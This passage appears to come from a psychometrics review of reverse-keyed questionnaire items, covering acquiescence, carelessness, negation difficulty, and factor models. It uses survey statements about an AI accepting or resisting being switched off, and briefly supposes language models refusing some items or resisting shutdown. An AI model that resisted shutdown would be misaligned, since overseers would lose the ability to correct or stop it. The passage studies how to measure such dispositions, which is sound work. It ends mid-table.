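On a scale made up of statements like "I am happy" and "I am not happy", the agreeing person agrees with both and ends up with a middle score after recoding. The accepting person agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, which gives them the same top score as a very happy person. Because those answers are consistent, factor analysis cannot detect the bias, and balancing the scale does not cancel it. The bias becomes visible only if the scale also includes opposite words, because the accepting person also agrees with "I am sad".

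Agreement acquiescence does affect the correlations between items. After recoding, it raises scores on one half of the scale and lowers them on the other, so differences in this bias between respondents produce the kind of split shown earlier for the shutdown statements. The bias affects both halves equally, so it does not explain why only one half of the scale seems to need a factor in some of the Rosenberg studies.

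Researchers can measure this kind of acquiescence independently of the scale they are studying by averaging a person's agreement with many unrelated statements. Weijters and colleagues did this in both of their studies, with 48 statements in Britain (such as "Fashion is irrelevant") and 16 in the United States. People who agreed more with these statements also agreed more with both halves of the self-esteem or optimism scale. Item order did not change this effect, which fits a habit that operates when people choose an answer rather than when they read the question. However, acquiescence measured this way explained a negligible share of the variation in the British answers and a small share in the American answers. The American measure was also unreliable, so it probably missed part of the effect.

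De la Fuente and Abad describe acquiescence as partly specific to the topic of the questions, although several studies have found that people's acquiescence is consistent across topics. If part of it is topic-specific, a measure based on unrelated statements will always understate it.

Results that look like acquiescence often have another possible cause. Schmitt and Stults cite a 1967 experiment by Trott and Jackson, who varied how fast people had to answer personality items. Under time pressure, the largest factor almost completely separated scales keyed "true" from scales keyed "false". With less pressure, this factor was only the sixth largest. It is usually called acquiescence, but careless reading could also have produced it, because people in a hurry read less carefully.

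When half the participants in an experiment receive a statement and the other half its opposite, answers tend to lean towards the statement given. The reason is again unclear. People may simply like agreeing, or they may search their memory for examples that fit the statement, so that someone asked whether they are talkative remembers talkative occasions. Weijters and colleagues call this second process confirmation bias. In the British study, people whose first self-esteem item was unfavourable reported self-esteem about 0.3 points lower on the seven-point scale. The American study found no such effect. Confirmation bias would distort scores without creating a wording factor, because it shifts answers to favourable and unfavourable items in a consistent direction.

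Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues (2018), in *Using reversed items in Likert scales*, gave 374 Spanish adults a self-efficacy test three times, at least a week apart: once with 20 favourable items, once with 20 reversed items and once with 10 of each. The mixed form was less reliable and less clearly one-dimensional than the other two, and its scores varied less. The researchers had expected scores to vary more if mixing reduced acquiescence, but it seems more reasonable to expect them to vary less, because differences in bias spread scores out on a one-directional form and cancel on a balanced one. Some of the reliability of the one-directional forms may therefore have come from measuring bias consistently. Carelessness could also explain the smaller variation, since recoding pulls careless people's scores towards the middle.

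### Difficulty in checking a negated statement

People can answer a reversed item wrongly even when they are paying attention and have no particular wish to agree. To answer "I am not happy", a happy person has to compare "happy" with what they believe about themselves, find that it matches, reverse the result because of the "not", and then choose "disagree". "I am happy" requires only the comparison and the choice. In an example from *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, someone who enjoys attention reads "I do not like being center of attention", checks whether they like it, finds that they do, and agrees because they have lost track of the "not".

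Swain, Weathers and Niedrich (2008), in *Assessing three sources of misresponse to reversed likert items*, tested this account in four experiments and an analysis of published data. They counted a misresponse when someone's answers to a statement and its reversal fell on the same side of the midpoint, which happened about 20% of the time. Errors and response times both increased with the number of mental steps needed to compare the statement with the person's belief, a pattern that neither inattention nor acquiescence fitted. This is the best evidence for the difficulty account, because people who skip the "not" have no reason to take longer.

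Eye tracking also suggests that people misanswer some reversed items because they find them difficult. Baumgartner, Weijters and Pieters (2018), in *Misresponse to survey questions*, reasoned that people who make errors because an item is difficult should look at it for longer, while people who make errors through inattention should not. They concluded that difficulty may matter more, relative to inattention, than researchers had thought. Words other than "not" can also add difficulty. Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2017), in *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?*, found that readers initially spend longer on words like "bad" than on words like "good". The link between reading ability and the Rosenberg scale's wording factor is also consistent with difficulty as a cause, since weak readers should make more of these mistakes.

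Errors on negated items don't necessarily produce a separate factor. Suppose that forward-keyed items correlate at 0.5, that the reverse-keyed items all contain "not", and that the average answer is at the midpoint. If everyone has an independent 10% chance of answering each negated item backwards, a forward item and a negated item correlate at 0.4, and two negated items at 0.32. A single factor reproduces all of these correlations, with loadings of 0.71 for the forward items and 0.57 for the negated ones, which are weaker measures of the same trait.

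Now suppose that a tenth of the people get every negated item backwards and everyone else gets them all right. The number of errors is the same, and the negated items still correlate at 0.4 with the other items. But they now correlate at 0.5 with one another, because the people who get one of them wrong get them all wrong. A single factor cannot fit these correlations. Difficulty therefore produces a wording factor only to the extent that some people find negated items harder than others do, and carelessness as Schmitt and Stults define it is the extreme case.

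Swain and colleagues call the 20% rate twice the level that earlier simulations had identified as problematic, but the simulations counted people who misread every reversed item, while the 20% is the share of answers counted as wrong. If everyone makes these mistakes equally often, even a 20% rate would produce no second factor. The answers counted as wrong are also probably not all mistakes, since they include those of anyone who truthfully rejects both "I am happy" and "I am sad".

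Weijters and colleagues did not test difficulty directly either. In their American study, most of the inconsistency remained after they accounted for measured acquiescence and carelessness. Difficulty could explain some of the remainder, but so could poor measurement of acquiescence and carelessness, or truthful answers from people near the middle of the scale.

### Truthful answers from people in the middle

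*Why Do People Agree With Both Regular and Reversed Items?* (Kam, Meyer and Sun, 2021) develops this last possibility with the height statements described earlier. People of average height reject both "I am tall" and "I am short", and they accept both negations. To see how this affects a factor analysis, suppose that a third of people are short, a third are average and a third are tall, and that all answer truthfully. The number after each answer is its score, with 1 for the answer that indicates more height.

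| Statement | Short | Average | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am tall | No: 0 | No: 0 | Yes: 1 |
| I am not tall | Yes: 0 | Yes: 0 | No: 1 |
| I am short | Yes: 0 | No: 1 | No: 1 |
| I am not short | No: 0 | Yes: 1 | Yes: 1 |

The two statements about being tall have identical scores, so they correlate at 1, as do the two about being short. But any statement about being tall correlates with any statement about being short at only 0.5. The eigenvalues of the correlation table are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so reproducing it takes two factors. The two pairs separate further as the share of average people grows. If average people make up three fifths of the sample, with the rest divided equally between short and tall, the correlation between the pairs falls to 0.25.

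The second factor reflects the difference between the two pairs of scores. This difference is zero for short and tall people and nonzero only for people of average height. The factor is therefore a U-shaped function of height. Height determines it completely, even though the ordinary correlation between them is zero. A linear factor model can represent this curve only as a separate variable.

Rečka and Elek (2024), in *A unifying account of spurious multidimensionality in psychological questionnaires*, looked for a curved relationship between a trait and people's answers in real data. They asked 12,158 people for their height and had them rate statements such as "Ordinary beds are too short for me" and, in the reversed direction, "I could play a dwarf". A linear one-factor model had a CFI of 0.917 and an RMSEA of 0.077. Adding a second factor improved these to 0.992 and 0.025, so by the usual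 criteria height has two dimensions. The items that departed most from the model's straight line tended to load most strongly on the second factor. A straight line relating the second factor to the first explained less than 1% of the second factor's variation, while a curve explained 28%.

This is persuasive evidence that curvature can create a factor, since height is one dimension. Curvature may not create all of it, because the 28% leaves plenty of room for careless answers, or for items that have something in common besides height. Still, the result suggests that improved fit alone is weak evidence for a second trait. Using data from 11,979 people, Rečka, Ježek and colleagues (2025) warn in *A unifying account and an empirical study of spurious multidimensionality* that deleting the offending items may throw away good measurements, because the extra factor still carries information about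 the trait.

If the problem comes from assuming a straight-line relationship, a model without that assumption should do better. An ordinal factor model treats each answer as showing which side of a threshold a person falls on, and each statement can have its own thresholds. Accepting "I am tall" can then require more height than rejecting "I am short". In the idealised example, nobody claims to be both tall and short, and an ordinal model can explain all the answers with one factor. With real answers, Rečka and colleagues found that ordinal models substantially reduced the problem but did not remove it, according to *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, a review that shares three of their authors. The review suggests that an even more flexible model might remove it, but nobody has shown this yet.

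Ordinal models also help to separate this explanation from carelessness. Woods used one in her simulation, with items that ranged from easy to hard to endorse. One factor fitted perfectly when nobody was careless, but a second appeared when 10% of people were. So if a wording factor largely disappears when a researcher switches from a linear to an ordinal model, people in the middle are a likely cause. If the factor remains, some respondents are probably doing something else, such as answering carelessly.

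The explanation does not fully cover negation. A person can be neither tall nor short, but everyone is either tall or not tall. Someone of average height rejects "I am tall" and accepts "I am not tall", which is consistent, and the two statements have the same scores in the table. Truthful people in the middle should therefore not produce a factor on a scale that reverses items only by adding "not", if they take the word literally. But they may not take it literally. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* describes research in which people take "not big" to mean "small". If people likewise read "I am not happy" as "I am sad", those who are neither happy nor sad can reject both "I am happy" and "I am not happy".

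If "happy" and "sad" are opposite ends of one scale, someone who agrees with both "I am happy" and "I am sad" is contradicting themselves. Someone who rejects both may also be contradicting themselves, or may feel somewhere in between. Researchers therefore learn more by counting double agreements and double rejections separately than by adding them together.

### What each explanation predicts

Several of these explanations probably operate in the same sample, so it may be more useful to ask how much each contributes than which one is right. To measure this, Baumgartner proposed in a talk on the 2018 study that researchers put all four kinds of statement in a questionnaire and compare their loadings on a factor defined by other, ordinary items. In an example on extraversion, "talkative" had a loading of 1.17, "not talkative" 0.75, "quiet" 0.36 and "not quiet" 0.45, ignoring signs. Using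 the opposite word lowered the loading by 0.55 on average. Negation lowered it by 0.17 and reverse keying by 0.26, but neither effect was clearly different from zero. These results favour a split by the word used over a split by negation, although "quiet" may simply describe an introvert less well than "talkative" describes an extravert.

The table applies the same logic to the happiness statements, with the difficulty of negation as the main source of difficulty.

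| Explanation | Expected groups after recoding | Other predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | "happy" and "not sad"; "not happy" and "sad" | Unhappy careless people reject everything; the split grows when reversed items follow a block in the other direction and survives an ordinal model |
| Acquiescence | Agreement: "happy" and "not sad"; "not happy" and "sad". Acceptance: "happy" and "not happy"; "sad" and "not sad" | For agreement, people's answers to unrelated statements predict the bias, and item order makes no difference |
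| Difficulty with negation | "happy" and "sad"; "not happy" and "not sad" | Negated items take longer; weak readers make more errors; no factor appears if everyone errs equally often |
| Truthful answers from the middle | "happy" and "not happy"; "sad" and "not sad" | People in the middle reject both "happy" and "sad"; the second factor is a curved function of the trait and shrinks in an ordinal model |

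## Factor models that separate wording from trait

Few questionnaires contain all four kinds of happiness statement. Most contain some forward-keyed and some reverse-keyed items. Researchers fit factor models to the correlations between these items to estimate how much comes from the trait and how much from the wording. The models differ in their assumptions about why items with the same key correlate with each other.

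The models all build on the earlier equation for a single answer. It becomes shorter if answers and trait levels both count from the midpoint of the scale:

x = kθ + b + ε

Here θ is the trait, k the key (+1 or −1), b the response bias and ε noise. Recoding multiplies each answer by its key. Because k² = 1, the recoded answer y is

y = kx = θ + kb + kε

The bias now changes sign with the key, while the trait does not.

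### One trait that looks like two

Suppose a large group of people answers ten forward-keyed and ten reverse-keyed items. Each item has a variance of 1, of which differences in the trait contribute 0.40, bias 0.10 and noise 0.50, and the three are unrelated. Two recoded items with the same key share both the trait and the bias, so they correlate at 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50. Two recoded items with opposite keys share the trait, but the bias has opposite signs in them, so they correlate at 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

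The first two eigenvalues can be calculated from one row of the correlation table. Each item correlates at 1 with itself, 0.50 with the nine other items keyed the same way, and 0.30 with the ten keyed the opposite way. Adding these correlations gives 1 + 4.5 + 3 = 8.5, the eigenvalue of a factor on which all twenty items load in the same direction. Subtracting the opposite-keyed correlations gives 1 + 4.5 − 3 = 2.5, the eigenvalue of a factor that contrasts one half of the scale with the other. The other 18 eigenvalues are each 0.5, so both the old rule of thumb and parallel analysis would keep two factors.

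Researchers usually rotate factors so that each item loads on as few of them as possible, which makes the factors easier to interpret. Here the rotation produces one factor for each half of the scale, with loadings of 0.71. The two factors correlate at 0.60, which accounts for the correlation of 0.30 between items from different halves (0.71 × 0.71 × 0.60 ≈ 0.30). Two related traits, such as self-confidence and a lack of self-deprecation, might correlate about this strongly, but these answers reflect only one trait.

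*Awareness is bliss*, a study of how acquiescence affects exploratory factor analysis, found that strong acquiescence appeared as an additional factor in balanced scales. Ignoring this factor distorted the loadings, and so did rotating it in the usual way. Target rotation, in which the researcher specifies some of the expected loadings in advance, avoided the distortion.

If the trait instead contributes 0.10 and the bias 0.40, items with the same key still correlate at 0.50 after recoding, but items with opposite keys correlate at 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. The eigenvalues are again 8.5 and 2.5, but the larger one now corresponds to the contrast between the halves, which is the bias. A researcher who assumed that the largest factor must be the trait would measure how readily people agree. The negative correlation between the halves is a warning sign, and researchers have used it to check language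 models' answers. If trait and bias contribute 0.25 each, the halves do not correlate, and one trait looks like two unrelated ones.

### Rival models of the same correlations

The table applies the most common models to the original example, in which the trait really contributes 0.40 to every item. In the equations, λ and γ are loadings, f₁ and f₂ are separate factors for the two halves, w is a wording factor, and e is the residual, the part of an answer the factors don't explain. The models have between 40 and 85 parameters, which researchers estimate from the 210 variances and covariances of the twenty items.

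| Model | Recoded answer | Parameters | Fit | Variance due to trait, forward-keyed items | Variance due to trait, reverse-keyed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | λθ + e | 40 | Poor | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Two correlated factors | λf₁ + e, or λf₂ + e | 41 | Exact | 0.50 (first trait) | 0.50 (second trait) |
| One trait, correlated residuals among reverse-keyed items | λθ + e | 85 | Exact | 0.50 | 0.18 |
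| One trait, wording factor for reverse-keyed items | λθ + e, or λθ + γw + e | 50 | Exact | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One trait, wording factor for each direction (bifactor) | λθ + γw₁ + e, or λθ + γw₂ + e | 60 | Exact | Anything from 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.09 divided by the forward value |
| One trait, random intercept | λθ + kb + e | 41 | Exact | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The one-factor model assumes that items correlate only because of the trait. At best fit, it predicts a correlation of 0.39 for every pair here, which is too low for pairs with the same key and too high for pairs with opposite keys. In a large sample, its CFI would be about 0.79 and its RMSEA about 0.11. The model can be estimated with only three items, but it fits poorly.

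A second factor adds one parameter, the correlation of 0.60 between the factors, and makes the fit exact. This model assumes that each half measures something distinct, but does not specify whether the difference comes from content or wording. It needs at least two items in each half if the factors are correlated, or three if they are not. If the factors correlate at 1, the model reduces to the one-factor model.

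Other models keep a single trait and account for the wording separately. The least restrictive option lets the residuals of the reverse-keyed items correlate in any pattern, without assuming a common cause, and adds a parameter for each of the 45 pairs. Vispoel and colleagues note that software usually has no trouble estimating such models. However, they also note that the models mix the effect of wording with measurement error, so researchers cannot use them to calculate the size of the wording effect.

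Researchers cannot free all the residual correlations among the forward-keyed items and all those among the reverse-keyed items at once. Only the correlations between opposite-keyed items would then contain information about the trait, and each is the product of a forward-keyed item's loading and a reverse-keyed item's loading. Doubling all the forward loadings and halving all the reverse ones leaves every product unchanged, so no amount of data could determine the loadings.

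A wording factor for the reverse-keyed items replaces the 45 residual correlations with ten loadings. This assumes that one underlying variable produces all of those correlations, and model fit often cannot show whether that is true. When Schweizer, Gold and colleagues (2023) compared models of a method effect, a model with correlated residuals fit as well as one with a factor whose loadings they had fixed in advance.

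In the example, both kinds of model overstate the trait in one half and understate it in the other. The forward-keyed items have no wording factor, so the model includes their bias in the trait, which appears to contribute 0.50 instead of 0.40 and has a loading of 0.71. To reproduce the correlation of 0.30 between the halves, the reverse-keyed items must have a trait loading of 0.30/0.71 = 0.42, so the trait explains 0.18 of their variance. The wording factor accounts for the other 0.32 of their shared variance. A researcher would conclude that the reverse-keyed items measure wording more than the trait, even though both halves contain the same small bias.

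A model that assigns the wording factor to the forward-keyed items instead would fit equally well but lead to the opposite conclusion. With real items, whose loadings vary, one version usually fits better. Still, the ambiguity may help explain why researchers have disagreed about which half of the Rosenberg scale shows the effect.

### When a bifactor model has no single solution

A model with a trait factor and a wording factor for each direction is a bifactor model, in which every item loads on a general factor and on at most one narrower factor. The standard version assumes that all the factors are uncorrelated. Its appeal is that neither half of the scale defines the trait alone, but in the example it has infinitely many solutions that fit exactly. The trait's contribution to the forward-keyed items could be any value from 0.18 to 0.50, because the loadings on the reverse-keyed items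 and the two wording factors adjust to compensate.

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability of Bifactor Models*, proved exactly when the standard model has a unique solution. At least three items must load on each narrower factor. If there are only two such factors, as with positive and negative wording, the trait must also affect both halves, and it must be possible to divide at least one half into two groups so that the ratio of trait loading to wording loading differs between items within each group. In the example, this ratio is the same for every item in a half, so no division works.

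According to Fang and colleagues, a half with four or more items generally meets this last condition, so the five-item halves of the Rosenberg scale normally would. But if the items in each half have nearly the same ratio, the data will provide little basis for choosing between very different solutions, and the estimates are likely to be unstable.

The problem also affects attempts to interpret a wording factor by relating it to an outside measure. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* shows that a bifactor model has no unique solution if the items do not differ in their loadings and both the general and specific factors are related to the outcome. This happened in the paper's own intelligence data, where the loadings did not differ significantly. Dropping one of the specific factors avoids the problem, but Vispoel and colleagues point out that this changes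 what the general factor measures.

No bifactor solution for the twenty items recovers the true structure, in which the trait contributes 0.40 to both halves. The bias is a single variable that lowers the correlation between opposite-keyed items from 0.40 to 0.30. Two unrelated wording factors cannot lower that correlation, so the model underestimates the trait's contribution instead.

### The random intercept model

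In an ordinary factor model, an item's intercept is the average answer of people with an average level of the trait, and it is the same for everyone. Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman proposed in 2006 that each person should have their own intercept. One person's answers might all be half a point higher than their trait would predict, and another's a quarter of a point lower. This shift is the b in the equation above. It affects every answer equally before recoding, so its loading is 1 on every item. After recoding, its loading is −1 on reverse-keyed items and still +1 on the rest.

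The researcher estimates only one extra parameter, the variance of b. In the example, the correlation between items with the same key gives trait + bias = 0.50, and the correlation between items with opposite keys gives trait − bias = 0.30. Solving these equations gives the true values, 0.40 for the trait and 0.10 for the bias. The model would also give the correct values in the swapped example, because the trait is identified by the keys rather than by the size of the factor.

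Modeling acquiescence as a factor with equal loadings mainly assumes that the bias is the same on every item and unrelated to the trait. The first assumption seems unrealistic, but violating it may not matter much. *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias* (Savalei and Falk, 2014) compared three ways of handling acquiescence and found that the equal-loading factor performed best overall, even when the true loadings were unequal. Ignoring the bias also worked surprisingly well when it was weak.

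The model cannot separate bias from trait if all the items are keyed in the same direction and load equally on the trait, because θ and b then have the same effect on every answer. Estimation can also fail when there is very little bias. In *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* (2021), a simulation study of the random intercept model, the software found a usable solution for only about 27% to 31% of samples with the shortest test and the smallest wording effect. The researchers suggest treating such a failure as a sign that the wording effect is small enough to ignore.

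The random intercept model gives the right answer in the example because the example satisfies its assumptions. If the two halves instead measured two real traits that correlate at 0.60, with no bias, the correlations would be identical and the model would still estimate a bias of 0.10.

### What reaches the score

The same equation shows how much bias ends up in a person's score. Let p be the share of reverse-keyed items. After recoding, answers to these items average θ − b, and answers to the others average θ + b. The expected score is therefore

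(1 − p)(θ + b) + p(θ − b) = θ + (1 − 2p)b

With only forward-keyed items, the whole bias enters the score. With six forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, as in the version of the Rosenberg scale that the American boys answered, a fifth of the bias remains. When half the items are reverse-keyed (p = 0.5), the bias cancels out, but missing answers can bring some of it back. If a language model answers all 50 forward-keyed statements but refuses to answer 20 of the 50 reverse-keyed ones, p falls to 0.375 and a quarter of the bias returns.

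If the word "not" adds a shift c to the reverse-keyed items alone, that shift enters the score as −pc rather than canceling in this way. *Controlling Acquiescence Bias with Multidimensional IRT Modeling* argues more generally that balanced scales and explicit acquiescence factors can both remove the bias from scores, but only under certain assumptions.

Balance cancels the bias within each person's total but does not change the correlations between items. A scale can therefore have a strong second factor and still give good total scores. In the twenty-item example, the average of the recoded answers has a variance of 0.425, of which 0.40 (94%) comes from the trait and the rest from noise. If all twenty items were forward-keyed, the variance would be 0.525, and the trait would account for only 76% of it and bias for 19%.

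Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability, ranks the two scales in the wrong order. It would be 0.95 for the forward-keyed scale and 0.93 for the balanced one, because it depends on the average correlation between items and so counts consistent bias as reliable measurement.

Dueber, Toland and colleagues (2022), in *To Reverse Item Orientation or Not to Reverse Item Orientation*, tested the effect of item direction in an experiment with 2,019 people. They wrote reversed versions of the items in three scales, on self-esteem, loneliness and belonging, and combined them with the originals to create four conditions. Scales that mixed the two directions had lower reliability estimates than scales with one direction. Including negative items also increased the variance of the scores. Cancelling acquiescence should reduce that variance, so something else must have affected the answers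 to those items.

Bias can also return when a researcher divides a balanced test into subscales that are not each balanced. Suppose the twenty items consist of ten forward-keyed items about shutdown and ten reverse-keyed items about honesty, and the two dispositions are unrelated. The bias then raises one subscale score and lowers the other, so the scores correlate at −0.10/0.55 = −0.18. If both subscales were forward-keyed, they would correlate at +0.18.

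### Better fit without better scores

More flexible models tend to fit better, regardless of what produced the data. Fang and colleagues note that the bifactor model usually fits better than other confirmatory models, regardless of which model is true. Dueber and colleagues found in their experiment that a model with separate positive and negative factors fitted better than a one-factor model in every condition. They still argued that each scale could count as measuring one thing, based on indices from a bifactor model that show how far the general factor dominates the narrower ones.

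A bifactor model can also fit well because respondents come in groups, such as pupils in schools or fictional characters played by the same few language models. Differences between the groups can make scores on many items rise and fall together, which looks like a general trait. Strauss and Preacher show with simulations and real data that ignoring these groups can inflate the loadings on the general factor and make a bifactor model look right when it is wrong.

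The 2021 simulations tested whether better fit leads to better scores. The researchers generated answers to balanced scales that measured one trait and had four answer options. They then made 40% of the simulated respondents inconsistent through carelessness, difficulty with checking statements, or acquiescence. These respondents misanswered 10% to 50% of the items. The researchers also had each respondent's answers from before the errors, so they could compare scores with and without the errors.

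The random intercept model fitted almost perfectly in all these conditions, while the one-factor model fitted worse as errors increased. In the most careless condition, where the inconsistent respondents misread every reverse-keyed item, the one-factor model's CFI was only 0.51 and its RMSEA 0.14. But its scores were no worse than the random intercept model's. The table gives the average correlation between each model's scores from the contaminated answers and the scores from the clean answers.

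| Cause of the errors | One-factor model | Random intercept model |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Difficulty with checking statements | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Acquiescence | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The one-factor model and the random intercept model both recovered the consistent respondents' scores perfectly, so all the error came from the inconsistent 40%. At the highest level of carelessness, the correlation for this group was 0.19 under the one-factor model and 0.01 under the random intercept model.

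On a balanced scale whose items load equally, models with and without an acquiescence factor rank people identically, because both use the average of each person's recoded answers. Acquiescence bias has already cancelled out of that average, so estimating it separately cannot improve the ranking.

Carelessness is harder to correct. Suppose someone's trait level is 1.5 points above the midpoint, and they read every reverse-keyed item as if it were forward-keyed. Apart from noise, their answers before reverse-coding are all 1.5 points above the midpoint. Someone with an average trait level and a bias of 1.5 would give the same answers, so the random intercept model assigns the careless person an average trait level and a large bias. The researchers likewise note that if a person misanswers one whole half of the scale, the answers don't show which half is correct.

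A careless person's wording score thus contains their real trait level. In the simulations, the wording factor became more strongly related to an outside criterion as carelessness increased, even though only the trait was related to that criterion. A wording factor can therefore predict an outcome without being a second trait or even a stable style of answering. This adds to the doubts about the Rosenberg wording factors' correlations with personality.

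The researchers also analyzed data from 329 Chilean undergraduates who had completed balanced scales of effort regulation, conscientiousness and self-esteem. The outcome was their grade average from university records, which cannot have a wording effect. For conscientiousness, adding the random intercept raised the CFI from 0.887 to 0.972, but the trait's coefficient for predicting grades rose only from 0.165 to 0.173. The coefficient fell slightly for effort regulation, from 0.383 to 0.374, and stayed close to zero for self-esteem. The conscientiousness wording factor did predict grades, with a coefficient of −0.145, but this result is hard to interpret for the reason just described.

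The researchers still recommend modelling the wording effect, because people may otherwise respond to poor fit by adding a second trait that does not exist. They also expect more benefit on questionnaires that measure several traits, where reverse-keyed items from different scales can group together, as happened on the aggression questionnaire described earlier. Their simulations covered only scales with one trait and equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items.

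García-Batista and colleagues raise a more basic objection to wording factors, which is that estimates from several studies suggest only 4% to 20% of respondents produce most of the effect. The two mixture models used to find these people sort respondents into a consistent class and an inconsistent class. In the simpler model, every recoded item loads at +1 in the consistent class, while the reverse-keyed items load at −1 in the inconsistent class. This model matches carelessness better than a random intercept does, but it does not recover the true scores of the people it flags, so the researcher has to exclude them.

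### How much of a score is wording

Vispoel and colleagues used a bifactor model to estimate how much wording contributes to total scores on their ten-item physical appearance scale. When they left wording out of the model, the trait appeared to explain 92.1% of the variation in scores. Adding the two wording factors reduced this to 85.6%.

Researchers cannot separate the trait from a person's mood on the day using answers from a single sitting, since both affect all ten items. The students had answered the scale twice, a week apart, so the researchers could add a factor to the model for each item and each occasion. An item's factor captures how a person reacts to that statement on both occasions, while an occasion's factor captures whatever shifts all the answers on that day only. The last column of the table comes from a similar study of the Rosenberg scale that Vispoel and colleagues cite,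 with the trait's share calculated as the remainder.

| Source of variation in total scores | Appearance, one occasion | Appearance, two occasions | Rosenberg, two occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 85.6% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| Negative wording | 4.4% | 4.6% | 6.3% |
| Positive wording | 4.3% | 4.0% | 0.7% |
| Reactions to particular items | – | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Occasion | – | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Random error | – | 3.2% | 4.8% |
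| All error | 5.7% | 9.8% | 14.1% |

Wording explains much more of the variation in some individual appearance items than in the total score. In the two-occasion model, its share ranges from 0.2% to 35.7% across items. For one negative item, wording explains slightly more than the trait does (30.5% against 29.3%). Wording explains less of the total score because the trait adds up over all ten items, while each wording factor adds up over only five.

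These shares depend on the assumption that the two wording factors are unrelated. In the twenty-item example, a bifactor model would attribute 19% to 24% of the variation in total scores to wording, depending on which solution the software found. The true figure is zero, because the bias cancels out in the total. If the wording effect in the appearance scale were a general tendency to agree, the reported 8.5% would also be an overestimate.

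A general tendency to agree is unlikely to be the main explanation, because it should affect all ten items to a similar degree. Wording accounts for less than 1% of the variation in three items and more than 20% in five others. Similar phrasing or content within some groups of items would fit this pattern better. The contrast between 6.3% and 0.7% on the Rosenberg scale is harder to interpret. When the items in each half have similar loadings, a bifactor model determines the division between negative and positive wording less well than anything else it estimates.

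## Ways of reversing a statement and how language models write reversals

Factor models for wording usually sort items by their key alone. To find out whether the word "not" has an effect of its own, a researcher also has to record which items contain it. The two properties can vary independently, as in these four statements about accepting shutdown:

| | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
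| Forward-keyed | I would accept being switched off. | I would not resist being switched off. |
| Reverse-keyed | I would resist being switched off. | I would not accept being switched off. |

Each statement results from two choices: the word ("accept" or "resist") and whether to add "not". Let w be +1 for "accept" and −1 for "resist", and let n be +1 without "not" and −1 with it. The key is then

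k = w × n

Replacing a key word with its opposite reverses a statement, and so does adding "not". Doing both restores the original direction, so "I would not resist being switched off" is forward-keyed, like "I would accept being switched off".

Which statements count as reversed depends on how the trait is named. If the score measured resistance to shutdown, all four scoring keys would flip, but the same two statements would still contain "not".

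Words with a negative prefix, such as "unwilling", are harder to classify. *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items* lists "I am unhappy" next to "I am not happy" as a negated statement, but also describes prefixed words such as "incapable" as antonyms. Anyone who counts negated items has to decide first how to classify these words. The simplest rule is to count only separate words such as "not" and "never" as negations, which makes "unwilling" an antonym.

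### Contradictories and contraries

"I would accept being switched off" and "I would not accept being switched off" are contradictories, which means that exactly one of them is true. "I would accept being switched off" and "I would resist being switched off" are contraries, which means that they can both be false but cannot both be true. For example, a model might object to a shutdown and tell its operators so, but do nothing to prevent it. Because this model neither accepts nor resists, it should answer "No" to both statements without "not" and "Yes" to both statements with it, which gives it a score of 50%. Its answers are consistent, but they differ according to whether the statement contains "not", as the answers of people of average height do.

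Some antonyms leave no such gap. A person is either alive or dead, and a program either stops or keeps running. The size of the gap also depends on which opposite the writer chooses. "Accept" could become "resist", "refuse", "reject" or "oppose", and a model could refuse to shut itself down but not resist when someone else shuts it down. According to *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, few opposites are as firmly established as "good" and "bad", and people disagree more about the less established pairs.

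Adding "not" produces a contradictory in logic, but readers may take "would not accept" to mean "would resist", just as they may take "not big" to mean "small". Linguists call this negative strengthening. People make the inference more readily for one word of a pair than for the other, and it is stronger when the opposites differ only by a prefix, as "willing" and "unwilling" do. A negation can also merely weaken a word, so that "not narrow" suggests something less narrow without suggesting that it is wide. These points come from linguistics, and according to the review, nobody has yet tested how much they matter in questionnaires.

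The meaning changes further when the negation applies to an adverb. "I would not always accept being switched off" is the contradictory of "I would always accept being switched off", but it is a very weak statement because a single exception makes it true. The table shows truthful answers from three models, with 1 for each answer that indicates acceptance.

| Statement | Accepts in every situation | Accepts in 95 of 100 | Accepts in none |
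|---|---|---|---|
| I would always accept being switched off. | Yes: 1 | No: 0 | No: 0 |
| I would not always accept being switched off. | No: 1 | Yes: 0 | Yes: 0 |
| I would never accept being switched off. | No: 1 | No: 1 | Yes: 0 |

The first two statements give the nearly perfect model the same score as the model that never accepts, and only the statement with "never" separates them. Reversing "always" by adding "not" therefore produces an item that repeats the original, while using "never" produces one that measures a different part of the trait. Adverbs of degree cause a similar problem. Someone who agrees with "I am not very happy" may feel neutral or may be miserable.

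### An experiment on the type of reversal

*Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure* (Zhang, Noor and Savalei, 2016) tested whether the type of reversal affects how people's answers group together. The study used the Need for Cognition Scale, which has nine forward-keyed and nine reverse-keyed statements about how much a person enjoys thinking. Of the reverse-keyed statements, three contain a negation and six use an opposite word or phrase.

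The researchers wrote three more versions of the scale, changing as few words as possible. The first had only forward-keyed statements. The second had only reverse-keyed statements, all using opposites. The third also had only reverse-keyed statements, but nine used an opposite and nine used a negation. For example, thinking abstractly is "appealing to me" in the original scale, "boring to me" in the version with only opposites, and "not appealing to me" in the third new version. They randomly assigned 1,266 Canadian undergraduates to the four versions, with 312 to 320 students answering each.

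They then divided the items into two groups of nine, A and B, and fitted four models to each version. The first model has one factor, the second has two correlated factors, one for each group, and the other two have a trait factor plus a method factor for either group A or group B. In the first three versions, group A contains the nine items that are reverse-keyed in the original scale and group B the nine that are forward-keyed, even where the rewriting has removed this difference. In the last version, group A contains the opposites and group B the negated items. The table gives each model's CFI.

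| Version | One factor | Two factors | Trait and method factor for A | Trait and method factor for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, mixed directions | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
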